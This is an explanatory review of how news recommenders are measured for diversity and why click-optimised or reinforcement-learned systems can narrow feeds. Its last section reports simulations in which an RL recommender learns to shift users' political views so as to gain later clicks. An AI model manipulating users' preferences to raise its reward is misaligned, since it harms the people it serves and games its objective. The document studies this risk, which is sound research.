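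Researchers often use a publisher's political leaning as a convenient proxy for an article's viewpoint. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) offers some support for this. It used a language model to label articles from six major outlets on two recent issues, and the outlets' stances differed in line with their known editorial positions. But this pattern holds on average, and a left-wing guest column in a conservative newspaper would still count as conservative.

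### Calibration

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) compares a recommendation list with the user's own history. If someone has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, a calibrated list would be about 70% romance and 30% action.

Systems that aim only for accuracy can miss this target badly. If the only data available is that the viewer chooses romance 70% of the time and action 30%, recommending only romance will be right 70% of the time, while a 70/30 mix will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Adding data on which films are popular doesn't necessarily help. In the film ratings Steck used, the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth. This viewer is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so even the tenth romance film is more likely to be watched than the top action film, and all ten places go to romance.

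To score a list, Steck uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of shares is from another:

$$C_{KL}=\sum_g p(g)\ln\frac{p(g)}{\tilde q(g)}$$

Here $p(g)$ is the share of genre *g* in the person's history and $\tilde q(g)$ is its share in the list, after mixing in 1% of *p* to avoid dividing by zero. A perfectly calibrated list scores 0. The formula penalises neglect of small interests, since cutting a genre from 2% to 1% raises the score more than cutting one from 50% to 49%.

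The table applies it to a news reader with a history of 60% sport, 30% politics and 10% culture.

| List of ten articles | Calibration score (0 is best) | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sport | 1.54 | 1.0 |
| Eight sport, one politics, one culture | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| Six sport, three politics, one culture | 0 | 2.5 |
| Two each on sport, politics, culture, economics and science | 0.70 | 5.0 |

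The most varied list has a worse calibration score than the list that is 80% sport. For someone who has only clicked on football, a perfectly calibrated list is all football. If earlier recommendations helped to produce that history, calibration preserves their effect. Calibration keeps a reader's smaller interests in the list, but it can't introduce new ones.

Steck notes that diversity may help someone out of a filter bubble, while calibration as he first defines it does not. He proposes blending the topic shares in the reader's history with a broader set, such as equal shares for every topic. Giving the equal shares a weight of 20% in the news example changes the target to 52% sport, 28% politics, 12% culture and 4% each for economics and science. In a list of ten, though, 4% is less than half an article, so each new topic might appear only every few visits.

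### What variety is for

Whether an all-football feed is a problem depends on what news is supposed to do for people. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) argues that the answer differs between theories of democracy. In the liberal tradition, citizens decide for themselves what they need to know. A feed of cat videos and celebrity news can be fine if people freely choose it, as long as they learn enough to vote and hear about acute crises. The recommender needn't supply that information if the rest of the site does. A liberal would worry more about software that gets people's interests wrong or manipulates them.

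Helberger also discusses participatory and deliberative theories and, briefly, critical ones. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) turned all four theories into software requirements. A participatory recommender gives everyone the topics that active citizens should know about, though not necessarily in the same articles, and reflects the main currents of opinion. A deliberative one presents competing opinions equally and in a measured tone. A critical one promotes marginalised voices and readily includes angry or provocative content.

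They proposed five measures to go with these models. Two years later, *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) put all five on a scale from 0 to 1. Each RADio score is a divergence between a list of recommendations and something chosen for comparison, so a high score means a large difference, which is not necessarily good.

| Measure | What it compares | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
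|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, by topic | List and reader's history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, by reading difficulty | List and reader's history | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News events in two readers' lists | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Strength of emotion in list and pool | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | Viewpoints in list and pool | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
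| Alternative Voices | Minority and majority voices in list and pool | – | Medium | – | High |

"Reflective" means viewpoints should appear in proportion to their share of the pool, "equal" means each should get the same space, and "inverse" means the rarest should get the most. Turning theory into target scores involves judgement. For example, the text of *Recommenders with a mission* also specifies low Fragmentation for the critical model, but the RADio table leaves that entry blank.

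Four models don't cover all of democratic theory either. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* criticises research on news recommenders for relying mostly on liberal and deliberative theories and neglecting agonism, which treats political conflict as a lasting part of democracy rather than something to resolve through reason.

### Two lists, scored by viewpoint

A hypothetical example shows how Representation works and why topic measures can't replace it. Suppose 50% of the articles in a newspaper's pool argue for the governing party's position, 30% for the main opposition's and 20% for a small party's. One reader gets five articles on tax, housing, immigration, schools and energy, all siding with the governing party. Another gets five articles on a single tax bill, which support, in order, the governing party, the opposition, the governing party, the small party and the opposition.

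To score the tax list, RADio first weights each article by 1 divided by its position. The weights are 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20, so the top article alone gets 44% of the total. Summing the weights by party and dividing by the total gives the list's viewpoint shares, *Q*: 58% governing party, 31% opposition and 11% small party.

The next step is to choose the reference shares, *P*. A participatory publisher would use the pool's own 50, 30 and 20%. RADio then finds the midpoint *M* between the two sets of shares, measures how far each is from it, and takes the square root of the average:

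$$D=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

This is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it gives the same result whichever distribution comes first and cannot exceed 1. For the tax list it comes to 0.11. (RADio also mixes a little of each distribution into the other to avoid division by zero, which barely affects this result.)

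| Measure | Five topics, one party | One topic, three parties |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Effective number of viewpoints | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Representation, against the pool's shares | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Representation, against equal shares | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Representation, against inverse shares | 0.79 | 0.41 |

The first list is as varied in topic as five articles can be, but it has no variety of viewpoint. The tax list is close to what a participatory publisher would want but falls well short of what a critical one would want, because the small party gets so little space.

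One weakness of this method is that it treats parties as unrelated categories, so replacing a left-wing party with another left-wing party changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right party of the same size. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the shares would have to move along a political scale to match. It compares a reader's history with the recommendations separately for each topic, since someone may lean left on climate and right on tax.

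Short lists also necessarily score high. If each reader got just one article, and the newspaper distributed the articles in the pool's exact proportions, the average Representation score would be 0.65 even though the audience as a whole saw a representative selection. According to *Recommenders with a mission*, the deliberative model requires the recommendations taken together to be balanced, but each list need not be. Averaging the scores of separate lists doesn't test whether the recommendations are balanced overall.

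Divergence also measures how far a list differs from the pool, but not in which direction. Suppose 20% of the voices in the pool belong to minorities. A list that doubles their share to 40% has an Alternative Voices score of 0.19, and a list that excludes them completely scores 0.33. A critical publisher looking for a high score would pick the wrong list. The 2020 version of the measure was a ratio and would have scored the first list higher, at 2.7 against 0. Anyone using RADio for this purpose should therefore report the minority share as well as the score.

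### Who supplies the labels

The example assumed that every article came with a correct viewpoint label, but in practice labelling viewpoints is the hardest part. The fullest account is the extended version of the RADio paper by Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), also titled *RADio*. They used software to find the names of people and organisations in each article, then identified politicians and parties by looking the names up in Wikidata, a public database. This method records who appears in an article but not which side the article takes, so an attack on the opposition counts as presence for the opposition.

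Minority voices are even harder to measure. The software counted a person as a minority voice if it could not match the name to a Wikipedia page, so it would include a passer-by from the majority population but exclude a well-known politician from an ethnic minority. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call this largely oversimplified. *Recommenders with a mission* had already warned that no method reliably detects all the relevant characteristics, that software often reduces gender to two categories, and that a mention may be hostile or made from someone else's perspective. It asks that any system promoting some voices over others make its criteria open to inspection.

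People can label articles more carefully, but this takes time. For *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection*, annotators labelled each article's stance by hand. The researchers then had to decide issue by issue whether each stance was progressive, moderate or conservative, because support for a government policy could be any of the three. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) instead uses media frames, the aspects of an issue that an article emphasises, as the viewpoints in RADio.

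Rough labels may be one reason why RADio's viewpoint scores have so far differed little between algorithms. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested four neural recommenders and a popularity ranking on the Microsoft News logs. Representation, which is based on the parties mentioned, ranged from 0.12 to 0.14 for the neural systems and was 0.13 for the popularity ranking. Intra-list distance (ILD) was 0.98 to 0.99 for the neural systems and 0.92 for the popularity ranking, which indicates that the popularity ranking was less diverse. Topic calibration, which needed only the site's own categories, also showed a clear gap, with 0.57 to 0.58 for the neural systems and 0.65 for the popularity ranking.

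### One standard or many

Because measures often disagree, one response is to choose them by purpose. Vrijenhoek and colleagues reduce the choice to three questions: which feature matters, what to compare it with, and whether the difference should be large or small. Depending on the answers, the same score can be good or bad. *D-RDW* (2025), which tests a diversifying algorithm on data from Ekstra Bladet, aims for high divergence from the article pool because the pool mentions political parties unequally. A participatory newspaper would want low divergence on the same measure.

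Interviews suggest that publishers won't agree on one purpose. For *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people at a Dutch public broadcaster, a library and a news organisation, and asked each to pick a diverse set of five items from fifteen. Ideas of diversity varied widely among the three organisations, even though all have a public mission. The researchers conclude that a standard definition is unlikely, and that pursuing one may favour whatever is easiest to count. However, only two of the twelve worked for the news organisation, and the fifteen items may have shaped the answers.

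The argument for a standard is that researchers can compare and reproduce results. Custom measures also let publishers pick one that makes them look good. Vrijenhoek and colleagues themselves warn of "ethics-washing", in which a measure exists mainly so that someone can say they have one. Logé goes further than a common scale and proposes a minimum diversity score that the system must reach for every reader, since a good average can hide readers with very narrow lists. Nobody has yet established what that minimum should be.

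Studies may use the same name for measures they compute differently. *Democratizing News Recommenders* switches off RADio's position weights, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the original version. *Diversity of What?* notes that even for accuracy, supposedly standard measures are often implemented differently. Common software such as the *Informfully Recommenders* toolkit, which includes all five RADio measures, would help make implementations consistent.

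The two positions are easier to reconcile in research than in a newsroom. Researchers can test whether optimising for clicks narrows the news without agreeing on what news is for. They could all report the effective number of topics, the categories used and the number of clicks per reader, and add a viewpoint measure where their labels are good enough. A publisher still has to decide which differences it cares about, and should do so before seeing the scores.

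## Why optimising for clicks could narrow a feed: models and simulations

A diversity score can show that a feed has narrowed, but not why. A recommender trained on clicks could narrow a feed in four ways, and only the last requires readers' tastes to change. First, it may score each article without considering the others on the page. Second, the clicks it learns from depend partly on what it has shown. Third, it gets no data on topics it has stopped showing. Fourth, readers may come to like whatever they see most often.

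### Scoring each article alone

Suppose a reader wants sport on 60% of visits and politics on the other 40%, and clicks every article shown on the topic they want that visit. The page has room for two articles.

| Page | Expected clicks | Chance of at least one click |
|---|---|---|
| Two sport | 1.2 | 60% |
| One sport, one politics | 1.0 | 100% |
| Two politics | 0.8 | 40% |

Showing two sport articles produces the most clicks overall, even though the reader then finds nothing of interest on 40% of visits. To get a click on every visit, the site should show one article on each topic.

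Changing the goal isn't enough if the software still scores articles separately. Suppose the reader only has time for one article. The mixed page is now better on both measures, with 1.0 expected clicks against 0.6. But each sport article still scores 0.6 and each politics article 0.4, so the ranking fills the page with sport. The second sport article keeps its full score even though the first would already have satisfied the reader on the same visits.

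Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*. In their model, a user wants one type of item at a time, and items of that type vary in value. If every item adds to the list's value, the best list contains only the likeliest type. If only the best few count, long lists should be mixed, because each extra sport article is less likely than the last to beat the best one already there. Mixing can also help in short lists. For example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the reader uses only the best article, a list of three sport and two politics articles is worth 0.72 on average, compared with 0.50 for a list of five sport articles.

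The best mix depends on how much articles differ in value. For the 60/40 reader, the model gives these shares in a long list:

| How the value of matching articles varies | Sport | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| A few fixed levels, such as good or bad | 50% | 50% |
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 55% | 45% |
| Exponentially, with high values increasingly rare | 60% | 40% |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto, α = 2), with a few articles far better than the rest | 69% | 31% |

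The exponential case reproduces the calibrated list that Steck recommends. When a few articles are far better than the rest, another sport article is more likely to be a big improvement, so sport gets more space.

News slots hold few articles, though, and clicks are rare. At Ekstra Bladet, readers clicked about 4% of the personalised recommendations. Suppose an article on the right topic gets a click 7% of the time, which gives sport an average CTR of 4.2%. Five sport articles then have an 18.3% chance of at least one click, while four sport articles and one on politics have a 17.9% chance. So even a site that wanted just one click per visit would show only sport. This calculation assumes that a reader who ignores one sport article is just as likely to click the next. That is wrong for near-duplicates, because someone who skips one report of a match will probably skip another. Counting only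 the first click would therefore do more to remove repetition than to bring in new topics.

### Clicks that the system prompted

Suppose a site starts with equal amounts of sport and politics, and a reader clicks 60% of the sport articles and 40% of the politics articles. After each round, the site sets the next mix to match each topic's share of the clicks. The second page is therefore 60% sport. On that page, sport's share of the clicks is 0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or 69%, so the third page is 69% sport. Sport then rises to 77% of the page, then 84%, and reaches 98% after ten rounds, even though the reader's tastes haven't changed.

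Dividing the clicks on each topic by the number of articles shown on it would prevent this, since the click rates stay at 60% and 40% whatever the mix. Models that learn to tell clicked articles from unclicked ones make a similar correction, but profiles built from clicks alone, such as ZoRRO's, do not. ZoRRO's scores grow with every similar click, so topics it has shown often can end up with higher scores. *Deconfounded Recommendation for Alleviating Bias Amplification* (2021) describes a general pattern in which models trained on uneven histories recommend the dominant groups of items even more than the histories warrant.

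The correction also fails once a topic disappears. Suppose a site shows each reader three politics articles and drops the topic if none gets a click. Among readers who would click 40% of politics articles, it will drop politics for 22% (0.6³). Those readers can't correct the error because they no longer see politics articles to click. A bandit algorithm that keeps testing neglected topics would eventually detect the error, but it would lose some clicks while testing.

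Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a feedback loop among 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived each round, and each user picked one item they had not picked before. Users knew their own tastes almost perfectly but favoured items near the top of the list, giving second place 57% of the weight of first. Four ordinary recommenders were based on popularity, content, social connections and matrix factorisation, which infers tastes from patterns in everyone's choices. They were compared with a random recommender and one that used each user's true tastes.

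Chaney and colleagues measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, using the overlap under the recommender that knew their tastes as a baseline. When they trained the ordinary systems once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the baseline. When they retrained them every round, the overlap rose above the baseline and kept growing, without a matching improvement in how well the items suited users. The users who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those whose choices became most like their nearest neighbour's.

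The supply of items may explain part of the difference between the two conditions. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a simulation tool and re-implements this study, points out that each model could recommend only items that existed when it was last trained. A model trained once would gradually run out of suitable items that its users hadn't already picked.

This is evidence that retraining can make people's choices more alike, but Chaney and colleagues didn't measure how varied each user's own choices were.

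### Tastes that drift

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulate a user whose tastes change. The user has an interest score for each item, and a higher score makes a click more likely. Clicking an item adds a small amount δ to its score, and ignoring it subtracts δ. If δ is positive, interest reinforces itself, because items the user likes get more clicks and each click raises their score. If δ is negative, a click lowers interest, as when someone has had enough of a story.

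Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate when they move without limit from where they started. They prove that interest in a repeatedly shown item will degenerate if it tends to rise once it is high enough and to fall once it is low enough, which is close to assuming the result. Their appendix covers the opposite case, in which interest keeps returning to a resting level and no recommender can make it degenerate. The model therefore can't show that interests do degenerate, but researchers can use it to compare how quickly different recommenders would make that happen.

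The comparison used simulations of 5,000 rounds, each showing five of 100 items. Every recommender except a random one soon concentrated on the five items with the strongest self-reinforcement. The recommender given the user's exact current interests caused faster drift than two kinds of bandit, so better predictions made the problem worse. Drift was slowest with random recommendations, but it did not stop.

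Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model treats items as unrelated, so that liking one football story reveals nothing about the next. In their own model, a matrix factorisation system gives each item a score *s* based on its features and converts the score into a predicted chance of a click, σ(*s*). The user's true chance differs from the prediction:

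$$\text{true chance}=\sigma(s)+\gamma\,\alpha\,r(s),\qquad r(s)=2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}$$

Here γ is the user's sensitivity to influence, between 0 and 1, and α is the distance from the prediction to 1 for liked items and to 0 for disliked ones. The drift *r* is strongest for moderate scores and weakens for items the user already has a firm opinion on.

For example, an item with a score of 0.7 has a predicted click chance of 67%. With γ at 0.5, the true chance is 83%. The system records more clicks than predicted and raises the score, but the true chance also rises and stays above the prediction. For an item with a score of −0.7, the prediction is 33% and the true chance 17%, so the score falls. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the scores are in balance only when they are all zero, and that any small departure from this balance grows.

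They also ran simulations with 100,000 artificial items and with real film and song ratings. Predictions moved towards 0 or 1, and recommendations concentrated on items close to the user's original tastes. This happened faster for more sensitive users. Slower updates to the user's profile reduced the effect.

The model's weak point is that its formula for the user's tastes depends on the system's score rather than on what the user has seen. If the system raises its score for articles about sailing, the user immediately likes sailing more, even if they have not been offered any. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it assumes the very influence on the user's tastes that the model is supposed to explain.

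Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week trial on Facebook with two groups of about 37,000 people, all of whom had been seeing a lot of mildly sexual video. One group began to see less of it, and that group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The trial suggests that people were getting more of this content than they wanted, but it didn't test whether their tastes had drifted. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), systems can shift preferences even if they don't plan ahead, though those that learn over a long horizon have an incentive to do so.

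### Readers with mixed political views

*The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation Algorithms* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed simulation of political news, and it keeps readers' tastes fixed. It used 40,000 real articles from 41 American sources. Each article had its publisher's political leaning, on a five-point scale, and one or more of 14 topic labels assigned by software. The simulated readers were based on nine types from a Pew survey, such as "market skeptic Republicans", who lean left on taxes and trade. The recommender showed one article at a time and updated itself after each like or dislike.

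Liu and colleagues used as their baseline an "oracle" recommender, which was given each reader's true preferences. Any accurate system would show a committed conservative mostly conservative articles, so subtracting what the oracle would recommend let them isolate the narrowing caused by the algorithm's errors.

Readers with more extreme views got less varied articles and clicked more of them. The two recommendation methods made different errors. A content-based system, which matches articles by their words, recommended too many articles on topics where left and right use very different language. Collaborative filtering, which suggests what similar users liked, recommended too many articles on the most popular topics.

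Both methods served people with mixed political views poorly. Someone conservative on most issues but liberal on health care got more conservative articles about health care than they wanted. The content-based system learned partisan words from other topics and applied them to health care. With collaborative filtering, the larger group of consistent conservatives outweighed the smaller group with mixed views.

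In a follow-up paper, *Reducing Cross-Topic Political Homogenization in Content-Based News Recommendation*, Shivaram, Liu and colleagues (2022) built neural networks that give less weight to partisan words common to many topics and more to words specific to one. Recommendations for simulated readers with mixed views became more accurate. Part of the narrowing for these readers was therefore a prediction error, and fixing it improved both accuracy and variety of viewpoint.

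### Fresh news every day

News articles go out of date quickly, so Jiang and colleagues tested whether adding new items to the pool would break the loop. Even when the supply of new items grew slowly, the random recommender stopped causing runaway drift, and a bandit that always tries unseen items first more or less did too. The other bandit needed five new items per round, as many as it showed. The systems that knew the user exactly kept causing drift at every growth rate tested. When a system ranks by current interest, a new item with a moderate score can't displace an established favourite.

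A newspaper's constant supply of new articles prevents a reader from getting the same story forever, but the feed can still fill up with the same subject. Jiang and colleagues' "items" can be whole categories, such as sport, which remain after individual articles have gone. Systems that use embeddings also immediately treat a new football article as similar to old ones.

*Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues, 2018) simulated a news site that added articles daily for 45 days. In most versions, each reader got 50 top stories that were the same for everyone and 50 articles chosen for them. Reading about a category strengthened a reader's interest in it, especially if that interest was already above average. The table gives the entropy of readers' interests, which started at 3.63.

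| How the site selected articles | Entropy after 45 days |
|---|---|
| Similar to those read before | 1.21 |
| No recommender | 1.50 |
| All 5,000 articles available | 2.54 |
| Read by similar readers | 2.80 |

Readers' interests narrowed in every version, despite the fresh articles. This happened even when readers could choose from everything, so most of the narrowing came from the assumption about interests rather than from the recommender. Content-based recommendations increased the narrowing and collaborative filtering reduced it. However, the "no recommender" version is a poor baseline because it is a kind of personalisation. To imitate readers finding their own way around the site, it drew from the 100 recent articles that suited each reader best.

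Feeds can also narrow when users' interests stay fixed. In *The Impact of the Filter Bubble*, an earlier simulation of a social network, Gottron and Schwagereit (2016) gave 10,000 users fixed interests and new messages in every round. A filter showed each user the 20 messages it ranked highest. Messages about users' main interests began to crowd out the rest as soon as users rated them more highly. Well-connected users were affected most, probably because they received more messages and the filter had more to leave out. Here the content-based filter narrowed feeds less than one that favoured particular authors. How well content-based systems do in these studies depends a good deal on what they are compared with.

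### A little randomness

Two simulations found that adding a small amount of randomness to recommendations can backfire, even though it is an obvious remedy if systems narrow feeds by repeating what worked. When Jiang and colleagues added slight noise to the system that knew the user's interests, drift sped up because the system happened upon items that reinforced themselves faster than the user's original favourites. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again.

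*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* reports a similar pattern for a different reason. It uses a language model to simulate 200 users of film and book recommenders over eight rounds. The model simulates each user twice, once with instructions to explore unfamiliar categories and once with instructions to rely on the recommendations. The "bubble escape potential" is the number of categories recommended to the explorers divided by the number recommended to the others. A ratio near 1 means that exploring barely increases the number of categories recommended.

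More accurate recommenders generally had lower ratios. On the film data, TiCoSeRec, which predicts the next choice from the order of earlier ones, scored 1.24, while purely random recommendations scored 1.35. When the researchers replaced part of a system's list with random items, the ratio fell until about 30% of the items were random, then rose, passing its starting level at about 70%. They conclude that mild randomness doesn't relieve filter bubbles.

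That conclusion depends on using a ratio. If explorers see 12 categories and the others see 8, the ratio is 1.5. If random items then add two categories to each list, the ratio falls to 14/10, or 1.4, even though everyone sees more variety. The score for random recommendations is also odd, because a random system ignores what users do and the ratio ought to be close to 1. The most likely explanation is that the explorers, who had the highest activity setting, looked through more pages and so saw more categories. The measure may therefore partly reflect how much people browse. The experiment is a reason to doubt that a few random items help a user who wants to explore get out of a narrow feed, but it isn't evidence that random items make lists narrower.

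### From simulated readers to real ones

The simulations show that a feed can narrow even when tastes stay fixed and new articles keep arriving. They are much less informative about how far it would narrow, because that depends on quantities such as γ or δ, which researchers chose rather than measured. Small changes in behaviour can also reverse a prediction. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) examines why automated accounts that follow every recommendation end up with increasingly extreme content, while records of real people suggest that they mostly reach such content in other ways. In its model, users choose among recommendations according to their own tastes, and extreme topics appeal strongly to only a few. A recommender can then favour extreme content without most people consuming it.

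Language models may make simulated users more flexible, but not necessarily more realistic. The simulated users in the escape experiment matched real users' preferences about 68% of the time, and gave the lowest rating to only 0.1% of films, compared with 5.6% for real users. Users who rarely dislike anything provide little feedback that would lead a recommender to change what it shows them.

Matching a trend in real data is a weak test of a model. Sonoda and colleagues point out that the reading of 1,037 new subscribers to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei became less varied over about five weeks, as in their model. But Nikkei had no personalised recommender at the time, and new subscribers may look around at first and then settle into habits. A model without self-reinforcing interests could produce the same decline.

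A better test is to make a prediction and then check it with real people. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, using 102 American voters and articles from the 2021 dataset. Half the voters used an ordinary recommender that learned from up-votes and down-votes, and the other half could also adjust its settings. Based on the earlier simulation, the researchers expected the ordinary system to recommend more extreme and less varied articles over time.

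Only half of that prediction held. Over 30 votes, which took about an hour, the political variety of the ordinary system's top 200 articles fell by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the articles didn't become more extreme and, if anything, became slightly less so. Even the loss of variety is hard to interpret, because the system started from a questionnaire and its first lists may have been broader than people wanted. Unlike the simulation, an experiment on real people has no oracle to show what their true tastes would produce. This one also had no group whose recommender stopped learning, so we can't tell whether the system was narrowing people's news or learning their tastes.

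## Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning can be rewarded for later clicks as well as the next one, so it could recommend more varied news if repetition drives readers away. But it could also increase later clicks by shifting readers' tastes towards whatever is easiest to supply.

### Counting later clicks

*DRN* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an often-cited early system built for a commercial news app. Its core is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each possible choice.

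When a reader asks for news, the system starts from a state, which is what it knows about the reader and the moment. This includes the topics, publishers and names in the articles the reader clicked over the past hour, day, week and year, as well as the time of day. An action is showing a particular article. The network gives each candidate article a value, Q:

$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

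Here *r* is the reward for showing article *a* in state *s*, *s′* is the state that follows, and the last term is the value of the best article to show next. Because that value includes the value of the article after it, the estimate extends several steps ahead. The discount factor γ controls how far. Zheng and colleagues set γ to 0.4, which gave the best CTR in their tests. At that setting, a click at the next request counts for 40% of a click now, and a click five requests from now counts for about 1%.

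An example in the DRN paper shows why counting later clicks need not favour variety. A reader called Mike is equally likely to click on a thunderstorm warning and on a story about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. After the warning he needs no more news about the storm, but after the Bryant story he will probably read more about basketball. DRN therefore recommends the basketball story. Counting later clicks favours subjects that lead to more reading, often on the same subject.

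DRN's reward also includes return visits. Each reader has an activity score that starts at 0.5, decays while the reader is away and rises by 0.32 with each visit, up to a maximum of 1. For someone who visits once a day, the score drops to about 0.18 between visits and returns to 0.5 with each visit. The total reward is 1 for a click plus 0.05 times the activity score, so a visit adds about 0.016. This bonus would favour varied news only if variety brought readers back sooner.

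### Exploring with an altered copy

Showing a random article now and then is the simplest way to explore, but on a news app most random articles won't interest the reader. DRN instead uses dueling bandit gradient descent, which tries out a slightly different version of the whole ranking.

The system copies its network and changes each weight in the copy by a random amount of up to 10%. Both networks rank the available articles, and the system mixes the two rankings into one list, favouring articles near the top of each. It moves the main network's weights a small step towards the copy's only if the copy's articles get a better response. The system makes this comparison every half hour, and once an hour it also retrains the main network on stored clicks and visits.

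Because the copy differs only slightly, it tends to choose articles close to what the reader already likes. It might suggest athletics to a football fan but is unlikely to suggest opera. This protects the click-through rate but limits how far the system can explore beyond the reader's known interests.

### A month on a live news app

Zheng and colleagues tested ten methods on the app for a month, dividing 64,610 readers evenly among the methods, about 6,500 each. Every request returned 20 articles. For the bandits and the versions of DRN, the table shows the intra-list similarity (ILS) of the articles readers clicked. A lower ILS means the articles were more diverse.

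| Method | CTR | ILS of clicked articles |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, a bandit | 0.0075 | 0.2636 |
| HLinUCB, a bandit that also learns hidden features | 0.0085 | 0.1323 |
| DRN's network, immediate clicks only | 0.0100 | 0.1546 |
| With future reward | 0.0111 | 0.1935 |
| With future reward and activity score | 0.0089 | 0.1713 |
| The same, with random exploration | 0.0083 | 0.1907 |
| The same, with an altered copy instead (full DRN) | 0.0113 | 0.1216 |

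Counting future reward raised CTR by 11% but made the clicked articles more alike, which is consistent with the basketball example. The full system had the highest CTR and the lowest similarity. Adding random exploration slightly lowered CTR and made the clicked articles slightly more alike. Zheng and colleagues suggest that readers ignored the unrelated articles and went back to their usual subjects, in which case showing people more varied articles can make their reading less varied.

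The two bandits, LinUCB and HLinUCB, both add a bonus to articles whose appeal is still uncertain, but LinUCB had the highest similarity of all ten methods and HLinUCB the second lowest. The details of how a learner represents readers and articles evidently matter more than its general type.

These scores describe the articles readers clicked, not the ones they were shown. At a CTR of about 1%, a list of 20 articles gets only 0.2 clicks on average, so most lists don't provide a pair of clicked articles to compare. Zheng and colleagues must have pooled clicks from several requests, but they don't explain how. Clicks spread over two weeks will usually cover more events than clicks from one evening, whatever the algorithm, so the pooling method can affect the scores. They also calculated similarity from word counts, which can miss that two articles are about the same subject.

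The results have no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell real effects from chance. For example, adding the activity score apparently cut CTR by a fifth, even though the score is a small part of the reward. Zheng and colleagues also don't report whether adding it made readers return more often. Since each method has one similarity score for the whole month, the trial can't show whether anyone's reading narrowed over time. It is best seen as an early demonstration that future reward and exploration can have opposite effects on diversity.

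### Making readers easier to predict

A click predictor can narrow a feed through the feedback loop between recommendations and clicks. Reinforcement learning may add a further risk, because it can train a system to increase later clicks as well as the next one. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examine the risk that such a system learns to change people's opinions because this brings more clicks later.

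One argument about these recommenders starts with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system's records for the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A model of the process therefore needs a hidden variable for each person's interests. Recommendations can change those interests, which affect later clicks. Because the system is rewarded for clicks, changing someone's interests can become a way to earn reward.

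Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between whether tampering is possible and whether it happens. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its reward by influencing users' interests. The system "exploits" it only if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on those interests.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this in a small simulation. A system made 30 recommendations to each of five users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user, for instance, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this on research in which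 exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

The system learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it first tried left-wing and centrist articles to identify the type of user. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, though these got few clicks, and spent the second half showing left-wing articles to a user who was now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whose interests it couldn't change, it recommended what the user already liked.

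Some arithmetic shows when tampering increases clicks. Suppose each right-wing article raises the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 5%. Showing only left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks (30 × 0.4). Showing 12 right-wing articles first would raise the chance to 72% and bring about 14 clicks in total, 1 from the right-wing articles and 13 from the 18 left-wing ones. If each right-wing article raised the chance by only 2%, tampering would never increase the total. Whether a real system could gain clicks this way depends on how strongly news articles affect people, which the simulation assumes and doesn't measure.

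Whether a recommender learns to manipulate users also depends on how far ahead it plans. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses the objection that opinions change too slowly for a system with a short horizon to take into account. The simulated system had a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, so a click 12 steps later was worth nearly as much as one now. At DRN's γ of 0.4, the later click would be worth about 0.00002 of an immediate one, and the strategy in the example would do much worse than the alternative.

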